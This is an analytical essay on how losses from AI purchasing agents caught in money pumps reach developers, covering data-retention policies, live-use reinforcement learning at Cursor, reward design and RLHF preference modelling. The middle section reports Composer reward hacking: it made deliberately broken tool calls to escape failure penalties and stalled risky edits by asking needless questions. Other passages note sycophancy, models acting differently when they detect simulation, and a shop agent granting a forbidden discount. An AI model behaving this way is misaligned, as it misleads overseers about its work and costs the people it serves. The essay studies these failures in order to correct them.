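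### Following one loss

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to buy equipment. The agent has $1,000 and an unopened printer, A. It compares printers on speed, running cost and print quality, and will pay $20 to swap a printer for one that is better on two of these three measures. Printer A is the fastest, followed by B and then C. B is the cheapest to run, followed by C and then A. C prints best, followed by A and then B.

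| Day | The agent pays | It receives | Reason in the log | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Printer A and $20 to one seller | Printer C | Cheaper to run, better prints | $980 |
| Wednesday | Printer C and $20 to another seller | Printer B | Faster, cheaper to run | $960 |
| Friday | Printer B and $20 to a third seller | Printer A | Faster, better prints | $940 |

By Friday the firm has printer A again and is $60 poorer.

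The three trades probably took place in separate sessions, and perhaps in separate accounts if different employees started them. The developer of the underlying model may be unable to connect them. Businesses usually have their own software send requests to a model through its programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has no reliable way to group API requests into sessions. Anthropic therefore studied individual tool calls, which are single actions such as placing an order, and could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent.

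Sampling makes the loop even harder to find. If a developer reviews a random 1% of sessions, the chance that all three trades are in the sample is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Reviewing every session from a random 1% of customers would raise the chance to one in a hundred, for the same amount of reading.

Even a reviewer who reads all three sessions may find nothing wrong, because each exchange follows the agent's instructions and has a sensible reason. Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls on its API had some human involvement, but a person who approves exchanges one at a time can miss the loss for the same reason, since each looks like a good purchase.

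The loss may appear only in the firm's books. Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone carries out the financial trades its model orders. The books contain three payments of $20 to three suppliers, and a bookkeeper who checks payments against receipts will find that they all match. To find the loss, someone has to compare the week's spending with the change in what the firm owns.

The sellers are unlikely to report the loss. If they are unrelated, each has earned $20 from an ordinary exchange and doesn't know about the other two exchanges. If one trader runs all three shops, he knows what happened and would lose income by reporting it.

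Finally, a reviewer who sees all three trades together may still draw the wrong conclusion. The firm's needs may have changed during the week, or the agent may have learned something new about the printers. The reviewer might also decide that $20 was too much to pay for printer C. An agent trained on that judgment would learn to bargain harder and could repeat the same cycle of trades at $15 each. To rule out these explanations, the reviewer has to repeat the three offers, which requires their original wording, the agent's instructions and the same version of the model.

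### What developers may train on

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may train on many consumer chats, but by default they don't train on what business customers send through the API.

Anthropic gave existing users until October 8, 2025, to decide whether it could train on their chats (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The company presented this as a choice for users. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use the chats unless the user turns the setting off. OpenAI may also train on ChatGPT conversations until the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, ties training to a setting called "Keep activity".

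| Developer | Consumer chats | Business API traffic | How long it keeps API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May train if the user's setting allows it; keeps those chats for 5 years, others for 30 days | No training by default | 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged as a violation |
| OpenAI | May train unless the user opts out | No training by default since March 1, 2023 | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring; longer for some features |
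| Google | May train while "Keep activity" is on; deletes chats after 18 months by default | No training by default on paid traffic | 55 days for abuse monitoring |

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's data guide for API customers, and Google's *Data logging and sharing* set out the rules for business traffic. OpenAI's guide applies the same rule to its service for running agents.

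Companies are often allowed to train on the activity of a consumer's purchasing agent. Gemini can use a remote browser to carry out tasks only while "Keep activity" is on, so Google may train on those tasks. But Google Pay stores the purchases under a separate privacy notice, and Google doesn't train on transcripts of the phone calls that Gemini makes to shops. The companies also remove identities. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats from the user's ID before using them. This protects privacy, but anyone who looks for loops afterward may be unable to tell that the same buyer made purchases on Monday and Friday.

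Agents that trade for businesses mostly run on traffic that developers exclude from training by default. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls from early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half, and finance and e-commerce for no more than a few percent each. But Anthropic (2026) found that the share of API traffic devoted to automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. If most trading agents run on such excluded traffic, more trading will produce more losses without producing more training data.

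Customers can agree to share their traffic, sometimes in return for discounts or free use. Google offers API customers up to 50% off certain models if they let it use their data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes free daily use for eligible organizations that share theirs. The free allowance doesn't cover tool use, which is how an agent buys things, and enterprise customers can't share their traffic. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* covers only Claude Code sessions. A firm whose agent negotiates with suppliers also has good reason to keep its prices private, so the traffic that customers agree to share probably contains few trades.

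The developers keep API traffic for a while to look for abuse, but these logs are unlikely to help. Google's *Additional usage policies* state that the company uses them only to enforce its rules, not to train models. The developers are also looking for customers who misuse the model, but in the printer case the customer is the victim, and the sellers have no account for the developer to monitor.

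### How a loss can still reach the developer

The most direct way for the developer to learn of the loss is through a complaint, but the firm must first notice that it paid $60 and ended up with the printer it already had. The amount of evidence the developer receives depends on how the firm complains. When a business user clicks thumbs-down on a response, Anthropic stores that whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. But it leaves out raw content from connected tools such as Google Drive, and it doesn't combine the report with the user's other conversations. A thumbs-down on Friday's exchange would therefore record a purchase that looked sensible, without showing why the user disliked it.

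If a consumer has turned "Keep activity" off and sends feedback, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats. This would capture a loop completed in one day but not one spread from Monday to Friday. A written complaint is a much better record, because the customer can describe all three trades in one message. OpenAI may use support conversations to improve its models if the user has left training on.

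Complaints can also come after the AI company has deleted its records. Suppose the trades take place on March 2, 4 and 6, and the bookkeeper closes the month's accounts on April 10. Anthropic will normally have deleted its copies of all three by April 5, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Google, which keeps logs for 55 days, would still have them. The companies don't state in their terms how many complaints they receive or how long a complaint takes to become a training example.

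An incident report is written only if someone at the firm or the developer thinks the event is serious enough to investigate, and few people would investigate a $60 loss. If the same trick cost 10,000 firms $60 each, the total would be $600,000, but each firm would see only its own loss. Incident reports work best when the developer runs the agent itself, as Anthropic did with its office shop, because the developer then has the conversations, the accounts and the right to use both.

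Developers can also pay outsiders to report weaknesses. To report this one, an outsider must be able to lead the agent through the loop of trades and recognize that it is a loop. The report would give the developer unusually good evidence, since the reporter knows every offer and the order in which to make them. A researcher who builds the loop on a test account can also hand over the records without another customer's permission.

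Paying for reports has less effect on people who are already profiting. A trader who makes $60 a day and expects another 30 days before anyone stops him has $1,800 to lose by reporting. It would take a reward of more than $500, perhaps $2,000, to tempt him. Even then he could keep trading for a while and report later, though the risk that somebody else will report first gives him a reason to hurry. The scheme must also accept this kind of report, and a program written for security holes may reject a report about an agent that only made three legal purchases.

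Automated log review doesn't depend on the victim or the exploiter, but somebody at the developer has to decide to look for loops. Anthropic has shown that the scale is manageable. It used its own model to classify nearly a million tool calls, and its March 2026 report covered conversations from February 5 to 12, so that analysis took weeks at most. However, to protect privacy, the study of tool calls left out groups of actions that involved too few calls or customers, so a trick that had worked on three firms could be missing from the results.

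A developer can learn from logs without training on any customer's text. If aggregate analysis showed that purchasing agents often exchange goods in circles, an engineer could write new examples of the mistake. Whether a company's rules allow this depends on their wording. Anthropic promises not to *train* on business inputs and outputs by default. OpenAI promises not to use API data to train or *improve* its models, and Google excludes product improvement and development. Both of these broader restrictions could rule out even indirect use.

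The firm can also train on its own data. Several developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training a private copy further on examples they supply. The firm is best placed to connect the trades because it has both the agent's logs and its own accounts, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to use them. But someone there must still notice the loop, and the correction normally stays in that firm's copy. OpenAI receives the fine-tuning data for its own use only if the customer agrees. For reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores, customers who agree pay less to run the resulting model. Data from a few such customers could be more useful to the developer than a large volume of ordinary chats, because their scores could come from actual profits and losses.

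### Whether an agent's losses are easier to see than a person's

An AI agent can leave a copy of every offer, with the time and the reason it accepted, whereas an office manager who made three printer exchanges and ended up with the original printer would leave three receipts and a fading memory of the reasons. For consumer tasks, Google collects information about the steps Gemini takes, including the model's "thinking steps". A company can use software to search millions of such records, which no auditor could do with the decisions of human buyers.

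If the agent also keeps accounts, finding the loop takes very little computation. Write H(t) for everything the agent holds after trade t, and M(t) for its money. A program can flag any pair of times s and t, with s earlier than t, for which

H(s) = H(t) and M(t) < M(s).

The loss is M(s) − M(t). In the printer example, H(0) and H(3) are both a single printer A, and the loss is $1,000 − $940 = $60. The program only has to check after each trade whether the agent has held the same goods before, which it can do without knowing anything about the agent's preferences.

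Ordinary business would set off false alarms. A firm that buys paper, prints on it and buys more also returns to the same stock with less money, so the program must ignore goods that the firm has used up. It must also allow for a change of plan, as when a firm needs a photo printer for one week. A trader could avoid the test by returning a slightly older printer A, so that the holdings never match exactly. Catching this would require asking the agent how it values the two printers. Even so, a ledger would catch the simplest money pumps, whether or not the trader was trying to hide.

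Large-scale log analysis, as currently done, is less suited to finding these losses. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each. Detecting a loop spread over three sessions requires at least three sessions from the same customer. Anthropic (2026) has since raised its sampling rate enough to see usage patterns by the hour, but finding loops requires a longer history for each customer. These studies aim to describe how people use AI, so they don't show what a developer could find if it searched for losses.

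Anthropic already looks across requests when it considers the danger serious. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), on June 9, 2026, it began requiring 30 days' retention of traffic to its strongest models, including traffic from many customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. It explained that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden question. The printer loop is also visible only across requests. But Anthropic made the change to prevent espionage and other serious misuse, and a customer's $60 loss gives it much less reason to search.

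If an agent keeps accounts, the customer would therefore see the loss most clearly, having both the ledger and the strongest interest in reading it. The developer would learn of the loss only if the customer reported it. Firms that won't share whole transcripts might agree to send a short extract that lists the three offers, the agent's choices and the $60 loss but omits the suppliers' names. The extract would link the trades to the loss, which separate session records do not.

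## Updating a model's weights from live use

A customer can report a loss only after noticing it, and the developer must then turn the report into training data. Live-use reinforcement learning skips both steps. Software records what users do with the model's output, such as keeping or deleting it, and computes a reward from those reactions. It then updates the weights to increase that reward. A correction can reach users within hours. But the reward determines which behavior changes, and rewarding each choice separately can strengthen the habit that a money pump exploits.

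### Code completion at Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI. Its completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Often nobody could know what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion distracts them. In 2022, a rival product, GitHub Copilot, addressed this problem with a separate filter that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions that were likely to be wrong.

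In a simplified version of its scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore gives a higher average reward than staying silent exactly when p is above 25%. The average reward for showing it is 0.15 when p is 40% and −0.15 when p is 10%. A developer who wanted a threshold of 10% would set the rewards at 0.9 and −0.1. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

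Nobody tells the model what p is. It learns by a method called policy gradient: the model chooses among its possible actions partly at random, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely and those that earned a penalty less likely. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and r for the reward. Then

gradient of average reward = average of [ r × gradient of log π(a | s) ].

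Moving the weights along the gradient on the right makes action a more likely. The reward sets how far they move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. Silence has a reward of 0, so it has no direct effect, but it becomes more likely whenever training makes a rejected suggestion less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

The average in the formula covers actions that the current model takes, so the data must come from that model. Suppose the old model showed a suggestion half the time and the updated model shows it a tenth of the time. A log from the old model then contains the suggestion five times too often. The developer can correct for this by counting each occurrence as a fifth, but this can't supply reactions to suggestions the old model never made. Cursor therefore releases the new version to users after each update and collects fresh reactions. Rolling out a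 version and gathering data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, or 25 to 33 million requests at steady traffic.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of what Tab learned from live use was when not to make a suggestion. If, hypothetically, users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions and users would still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

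### Composer's five-hour cycle

By March 2026, Cursor was using the same approach on Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits whole projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Software in the editor turns users' actions into signals, covering billions of tokens (pieces of words) from conversations with the current version. Cursor's systems convert these signals into rewards and calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights. The company then tests the new version, including on tasks from its own engineers' work, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

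Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains on a model that was already good, as the method requires. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live use cannot build a model from scratch, because people who dislike a model stop using it and provide no feedback.

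Training on live use is also inefficient, because the model gets only one attempt at each user's request. In a simulation, it can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the developer can compare the attempts. Cursor therefore does most of its reinforcement learning before release, in simulated coding sessions, and uses live feedback for the final improvements.

Training on live use avoids the need to simulate users, which is much harder than simulating a computer. Cassano adds that models sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and behave differently there. A trader invented for training may also never try the tricks that real traders use to exploit a model. Live use brings real traders' offers into training, provided that the reward penalizes the losses those offers cause.

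### How Composer learned to escape penalties

Reward hacking means earning reward or escaping a penalty without doing what the developer intended. Composer did this in two ways.

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. The discarded examples added nothing to the gradient, so training never made broken calls less likely directly. It did make ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely, because they mostly fail, and broken calls took up part of the probability those attempts lost. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

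The developer of a trading agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the developer can calculate profit or loss only for trades with complete accounts, and leaves the rest out of training. Training would then make losing trades less likely only where the accounts are complete. The agent could drift toward trades with missing records, which would reduce its measured losses but not its real ones.

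In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not receive a penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate fell steeply. Cursor found this through monitoring and changed the reward.

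Composer learned from real use to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Asking removed the risk of a penalty but didn't make Composer any better at those edits. A purchasing agent that had lost money on exchanges could similarly learn to keep asking for confirmation. Tab also learned to hold back, but its reward discourages unnecessary silence. When a suggestion has a 90% chance of being accepted, staying silent forgoes an average reward of 0.65.

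Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation scores higher. This helps with behavior that users can see is bad, but less with money pumps, since the user may approve every trade. To detect excessive caution in a purchasing agent, the developer would need to track how many good offers it accepts, which requires an independent way to tell which offers were good.

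### A money pump under two kinds of reward

The printer-buying agent described earlier paid $20 for each of three exchanges and ended the week with its original printer and $60 less. Suppose its developer trains it from live use, with rewards like Tab's. Each exchange the firm's staff approve earns a reward of 0.75. The staff approve all three because each looks like an improvement.

| Exchange | Reward for each approved trade | Reward for the change in wealth over the week |
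|---|---|---|
| A and $20 for C | +0.75 | −60 |
| C and $20 for B | +0.75 | −60 |
| B and $20 for A | +0.75 | −60 |

In the middle column, training makes all three exchanges more likely. One round earns a total reward of 2.25. Ten rounds earn 22.5 and cost the firm $600. An agent that made one useful exchange and stopped would earn only 0.75, so it earns more by repeating the cycle. Live training on this reward therefore strengthens the inconsistency, and this happens sooner when the agent cycles faster.

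In the right-hand column, the developer waits until the end of the week and applies the same loss to every decision that led to it, so all three of the printer agent's exchanges become less likely. Cursor uses a similar method in simulation. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), long sessions consist of several stretches of work linked by summaries, and the final reward applies to everything the model wrote during the session.

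The pressure is not equal across the three. Suppose that all the printers are worth the same to the firm, that the agent accepts the offers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and that the trader gives up after a refusal. The expected change in wealth, in dollars, is

−20 × (p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃).

With all three probabilities at 0.9, the expected loss is about $49. Lowering p₁ by one percentage point saves about 54 cents, because refusing the first exchange also prevents the later ones. The same reduction in p₂ saves 34 cents, and in p₃ it saves 16 cents. Training will therefore mostly teach the agent to refuse the first offer.

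If training contains only bad swaps, the agent may simply learn an avoidance rule of refusing every paid swap. To prevent this, training must also include swaps worth making, so that refusing them lowers the agent's reward.

### What the system must measure

To reward final wealth, the developer must link the sessions and know the firm's goods and money at the start and end of the series. If the series stops at printer C, the developer also needs to know what C is worth to the firm compared with A.

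This value must come from a fixed list, based for example on resale prices or on what each printer saves the firm, and not from the agent's judgment at the time of each trade. If the agent always considered the new printer worth $25 more than the old one, it would record a gain of $5 on each exchange after paying the $20, for a total of $15, while the firm lost $60.

With such a list, the developer can reward each trade without waiting until the end of the week. The reward is the change in the agent's money plus the change in the listed value of its goods. Around a loop the changes in the value of the goods cancel out, so the three rewards add up to −60 whatever values are listed for A, B and C. The training system can also compute each reward separately, without connecting Monday's session to Friday's. Rewarding each trade is therefore harmful only if the rewards don't add up to the change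 in final wealth, as with approval. The list is hard to make because the firm may never have decided what faster printing is worth.

Without a list, the series has to finish first, which conflicts with the need for fresh data. A developer with a five-hour cycle could update the model 19 times from Monday to Friday, so different versions would probably have made the three exchanges. Cursor is running into a milder form of this problem. Composer now gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor has been trying to shorten its cycle, but Cassano expects the company will have to lengthen it as Composer's tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result.

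A reward for final results is also noisy. Suppose other events make a firm's weekly result vary with a standard deviation of $500. Measuring the pump's $60 effect with a standard error of $20 would take 1,250 firm-weeks with the pump and 1,250 without it, since 500 × √(2/1,250) = 20. Approvals, by contrast, arrive with every trade, so developers have a practical reason to reward them even though doing so strengthens the pump.

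Even a clear final reward doesn't identify which decision to change. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one remedy, a form of self-distillation. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the reminder toward its probabilities with it. A money pump is harder to correct this way because none of its exchanges is a mistake by itself. A useful reminder before Friday's exchange would have to include the facts that the firm gave up this same printer on Monday and has paid $40 since.

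### Learning without a reward, and from ordinary feedback

Several research groups in 2026 looked for ways to train models on richer feedback than clicks and approvals. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, used no numerical reward. They had small models play two text-based games without telling them the rules. In one, the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes, and in the other, it pushes a box onto a target. After each move, the model received a description of what had happened.

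After a set of games, the model wrote down general lessons from the transcripts, such as likely rules and strategies. The researchers then used self-distillation to train the model to play without the lessons as it would have played with them. They had the improved model play again and repeated the process.

In the box game, a model with 4 billion weights solved 7.5% of puzzles before training. Training on its lessons raised this to 21.4%, while training on raw transcripts raised it to only 7.8%. On the frozen lake, a 1.7-billion-weight model learned more from its own lessons than from those of the 4-billion-weight model. Its score rose from 7.3% to 31.1% with its own lessons and to 22.7% with the larger model's.

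These results suggest that training on raw logs of money pumps might achieve little, and that training on a written lesson, such as "check whether you have owned this before", could achieve more. But the game showed the model when it had fallen into a hole. In a money pump, the seller sends a polite confirmation and a receipt, so a model reading the transcript could conclude that the trades went well. Writing the lesson would probably require a ledger or a customer's complaint alongside the conversation.

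In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) studied learning against an adversary that adapts. Their agent had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried, over several turns, to talk it into breaking them. A program checked whether the agent had complied and assigned the reward. The system stored each conversation, trained on random batches of them while the agent kept working, and loaded the updates into the running model. To save effort, it trained only an adapter, a small set of additional weights.

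The attacker cut the untrained agent's compliance from 54.3% to 27.2%. After 100 scenarios, the best version, which used self-distillation, complied 75.2% of the time. Two methods that relied on the numerical reward alone reached 49.0% and 43.9%. Giving the agent examples from earlier scenarios to read, without changing its weights, resulted in 24.1% compliance, slightly worse than no learning.

Of the three projects, this one comes closest to exploitation after deployment. An adversary looks for weaknesses, the agent learns from its defeats, and the adversary tries something else. The best version complied 61.2% of the time on scenarios it had not yet trained on, so it learned more than how to resist individual attacks. However, all the scenarios came from one category of one benchmark, and the program detected every defeat. Someone would have to build an equally reliable check for money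 pumps before a trading agent could learn from them this way.

Ordinary users provide much messier feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split each user's reply into parts and sort them. A "Fix" is something any correct answer would need, such as a corrected fact. A "Spec" is an optional refinement that suits the particular case, and a "Null" gives the model nothing reliable to learn. One adapter learned the Fixes as default behavior. A second learned to decide whether an answer needed a refinement.

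For a purchasing agent, "You sold my printer and bought it back for $60 more" would be a Fix, and "I'd have liked a quieter one" would be a Spec. If the developer treated both alike, one customer's taste in printers could become the default for every customer.

With simulated users, the method raised average scores from 49.2 to 55.9 for one model and from 49.8 to 53.2 for another. With real users' feedback, it improved the second model's win rate on similar requests by only about one percentage point. An automated assessment found that the first reply contained fully usable feedback in 97.0% of simulated tasks but only 50.4% of real ones. Even when their feedback is usable, few real customers are likely to describe a loss as clearly as the customer in the printer example.

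Li and colleagues also trained the second adapter only on answers that needed changes. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, probably because the model began to "refine" answers that were already correct. Training on recorded exploitation carries a similar risk, because an agent that sees only trades it should have refused gets no practice at accepting good ones.

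### Whether later updates erase earlier corrections

Training on new cases can undo what a model learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fallah and colleagues measured this by dividing their 100 scenarios into five groups of 20 and testing the model on all the groups after each stage of training. For each of the first four groups, they subtracted the final compliance rate from the best rate at any stage from that group's own training onward, then averaged the results. The average loss was 4.2 percentage points for the self-distilled model, 5.4 and 8.3 for the two methods based on numerical rewards, and 8.9 for reading old examples. Chance accounts for part of these losses, since the best of several measurements is usually somewhat higher than the last.

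The age of the data affected how well training worked. The system reused each conversation for several updates, reweighting it as the model's probabilities changed. With one of the reward-based methods, performance improved as the maximum age of the conversations rose from 1 to 25 updates, then became unstable at 50. Dong and colleagues found that training on the model's own current responses left its general ability to follow instructions almost unchanged, while training on responses the model wrote when given the lessons caused a clear decline. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a second round of updates further improved results on a fixed test set.

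Corrections can therefore survive further training, at least for a while. But these experiments had at most a few rounds of updates on closely related tasks. A model updated every five hours would get 144 updates in a 30-day month, nearly all of them unrelated to money pumps.

Once a correction succeeds and the agent refuses the printer exchanges, traders stop offering them, so new data from live use contains nothing to keep the weakness from returning. Storing old conversations delays its return, but if the system discards them after 50 updates, they would last just over ten days on Cursor's cycle. Testing each version before release, as Cursor does, offers better protection. If the tests included the printer loop, the developer could block a version that had started paying again.

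### Which products learn this way

Few developers have described a live training loop in any detail. *AIGQ* (2026) describes one on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where a model suggests searches to shoppers. The model is updated daily by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on clicks. In a ten-day A/B test, the daily updates raised the click rate. Like Tab's reward, a click measures one choice at a time, so it would not show whether a shopper was happy with a month of purchases.

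Elon Musk's AI company said in February 2026 that its Grok 4.20 model's capabilities improved weekly from real-world use, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*. The method is undocumented, so the weekly changes might have come from live-use reinforcement learning or from ordinary retraining on logs.

It is unclear whether Cursor will keep updating its own model from live use. Musk's SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and Semafor expected Cursor's data to help Grok compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5, trained alongside Cursor, came out in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a model built from curated data and reinforcement learning on agent tasks, then shipped as a named release. Grok 4.7 followed the same pattern with a larger model and a longer training run. Neither description includes updates from live use. By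 November 2026, Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok under "Models" with no mention of Composer.

Periodic releases remain the norm. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), a December lecture, the researcher Nathan Lambert describes large reinforcement learning runs that last weeks and use about a million developer-built environments. DeepSeek, OpenAI and others train specialist models and then combine their skills in one final model. Anthropic and Google also release their models in numbered versions. Usage data can influence the next version, often through ratings of chat responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat product that went through seven versions between January and July 2024, with small A/B tests on three to check that better scores meant more engaged users.

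An agent that buys for a business will usually run on one of these periodic releases, so a correction to its weights must wait for the next version unless the firm trains its own copy. Many firms could run a small live loop. Fallah and colleagues ran theirs on two graphics processors with an 8-billion-weight model that anyone can download. The firm could also use its accounts to reward the agent for final wealth. But it would have too little data, because an agent that exchanges three printers a week makes 156 exchanges in a year. Tab handles that many requests in a fraction of a second.

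## User ratings and preference comparisons

Developers that release a model in numbered versions can still learn from its users between releases. A user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, or chooses between two replies, and the developer trains the next version on many such records. This preference data is cheap to collect and plentiful, but poorly suited to correcting money pumps, because the usual scoring method cannot represent a cycle of preferences and the person rating the agent may have profited from its mistake.

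### From choices to scores

The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts what people will choose. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. In the version that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give for language models, the chance that people prefer response i to response j is

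P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 people chose the first reply, its score ends up about 1 higher.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its earlier behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the ideal result of this stage:

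new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(β × r(y)) / Z.

Here β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also train directly on ratings of single responses, such as a thumbs-up, by making well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

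### How a cycle among raters disappears

Suppose 100 people compare three answers to the same question, two at a time. Sixty prefer A to B, 60 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, 60 against one alternative and 40 against the other. The best-fitting scores must predict each answer's total wins, and equal scores do that exactly, so the reward model predicts a 50% chance for every pair.

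The result would be the same if all 100 people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, or if they chose by tossing coins. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites earlier work for the general reason, which is that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses as a Borda count does. A Borda count adds up how well each option does against all the others and ignores which ones it beat.

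*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that even if each rater has consistent preferences, their combined preferences can form a cycle, as can those of a company board's members. Such cycles are probably common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches certainty as the number of possible responses grows.

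With equal scores, the factor e^(β × r) is the same for all three answers and cancels out, so each keeps its old probability. The raters' votes therefore don't correct any habit the model already had. Training on them also can't produce a cycle within this one question, because a single score per answer always gives a consistent ranking.

Zhang and colleagues replace the single score with a list of numbers for each response, which lets their model reproduce cyclic preferences almost perfectly. A developer could use such a model to discover that its raters' combined preferences form a cycle, but training on it would not settle the raters' disagreement. Research in this area often aims for a model whose answers no rival's answers would beat more than half the time. For a balanced cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, such a model would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

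### Why three well-rated answers can form a loop

Raters who judge the printer agent's exchanges one at a time will prefer "accept" each time, just as the firm's staff did. The agent can then earn the highest available score on all three questions while the firm loses $60.

Adding up the three scores would not reveal the loss, because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero. If the developer adds the same number c to the scores of both answers to Monday's question, the predicted choice stays the same:

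σ((rᵢ + c) − (rⱼ + c)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The total for the week can therefore be any number at all. The fixed list of printer values described earlier doesn't have this problem.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows raters to compare answers to different questions. This would put all the scores on one scale, and the paper argues that it can also improve the quality of the data. But raters who like all three exchanges would still give all three high scores. Having them compare whole weeks would be more useful, because few people would prefer a week of three exchanges that ends with the same printer and $60 less to a week with no exchanges.

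### When the person who gained gives the rating

Suppose an AI agent runs a shop that buys a printer for $170 and sells it for $200. The owner allows discounts only on damaged goods. A customer claims that a friend got $50 off last week, and the agent sells him an undamaged printer for $150. The shop loses $20 instead of earning $30. The customer clicks thumbs-up, while another customer, whose request the agent correctly refused, clicks thumbs-down.

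The training data now includes positive ratings for replies that gave in to exploitation. Suppose the agent used to grant 10% of discount requests, and the developer asks people to compare a reply that grants the discount with one that refuses it. If 90% of them prefer the reply that grants it, that reply's score is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 higher. The agent's original odds of granting a discount were 1 to 9. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds by e^2.2, or about 9, so the agent now grants half of all discount requests.

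| Who compares the replies | Share who prefer the discount | Requests granted after training, β = 1 | Requests granted after training, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| The shop's owner, on repeated occasions | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The customers and the owner in this example may all be rating honestly, but they want different things, so their ratings of the same mistake have opposite signs. Collecting more ratings from customers would not correct this, because it would only measure the customers' preferences more precisely.

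Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Weak training makes agreement more common if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is how often the model already agrees. Ratings therefore have no unjustified discounts to reinforce in an agent that never grants them, so training it to refuse beforehand gives some protection. Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it.

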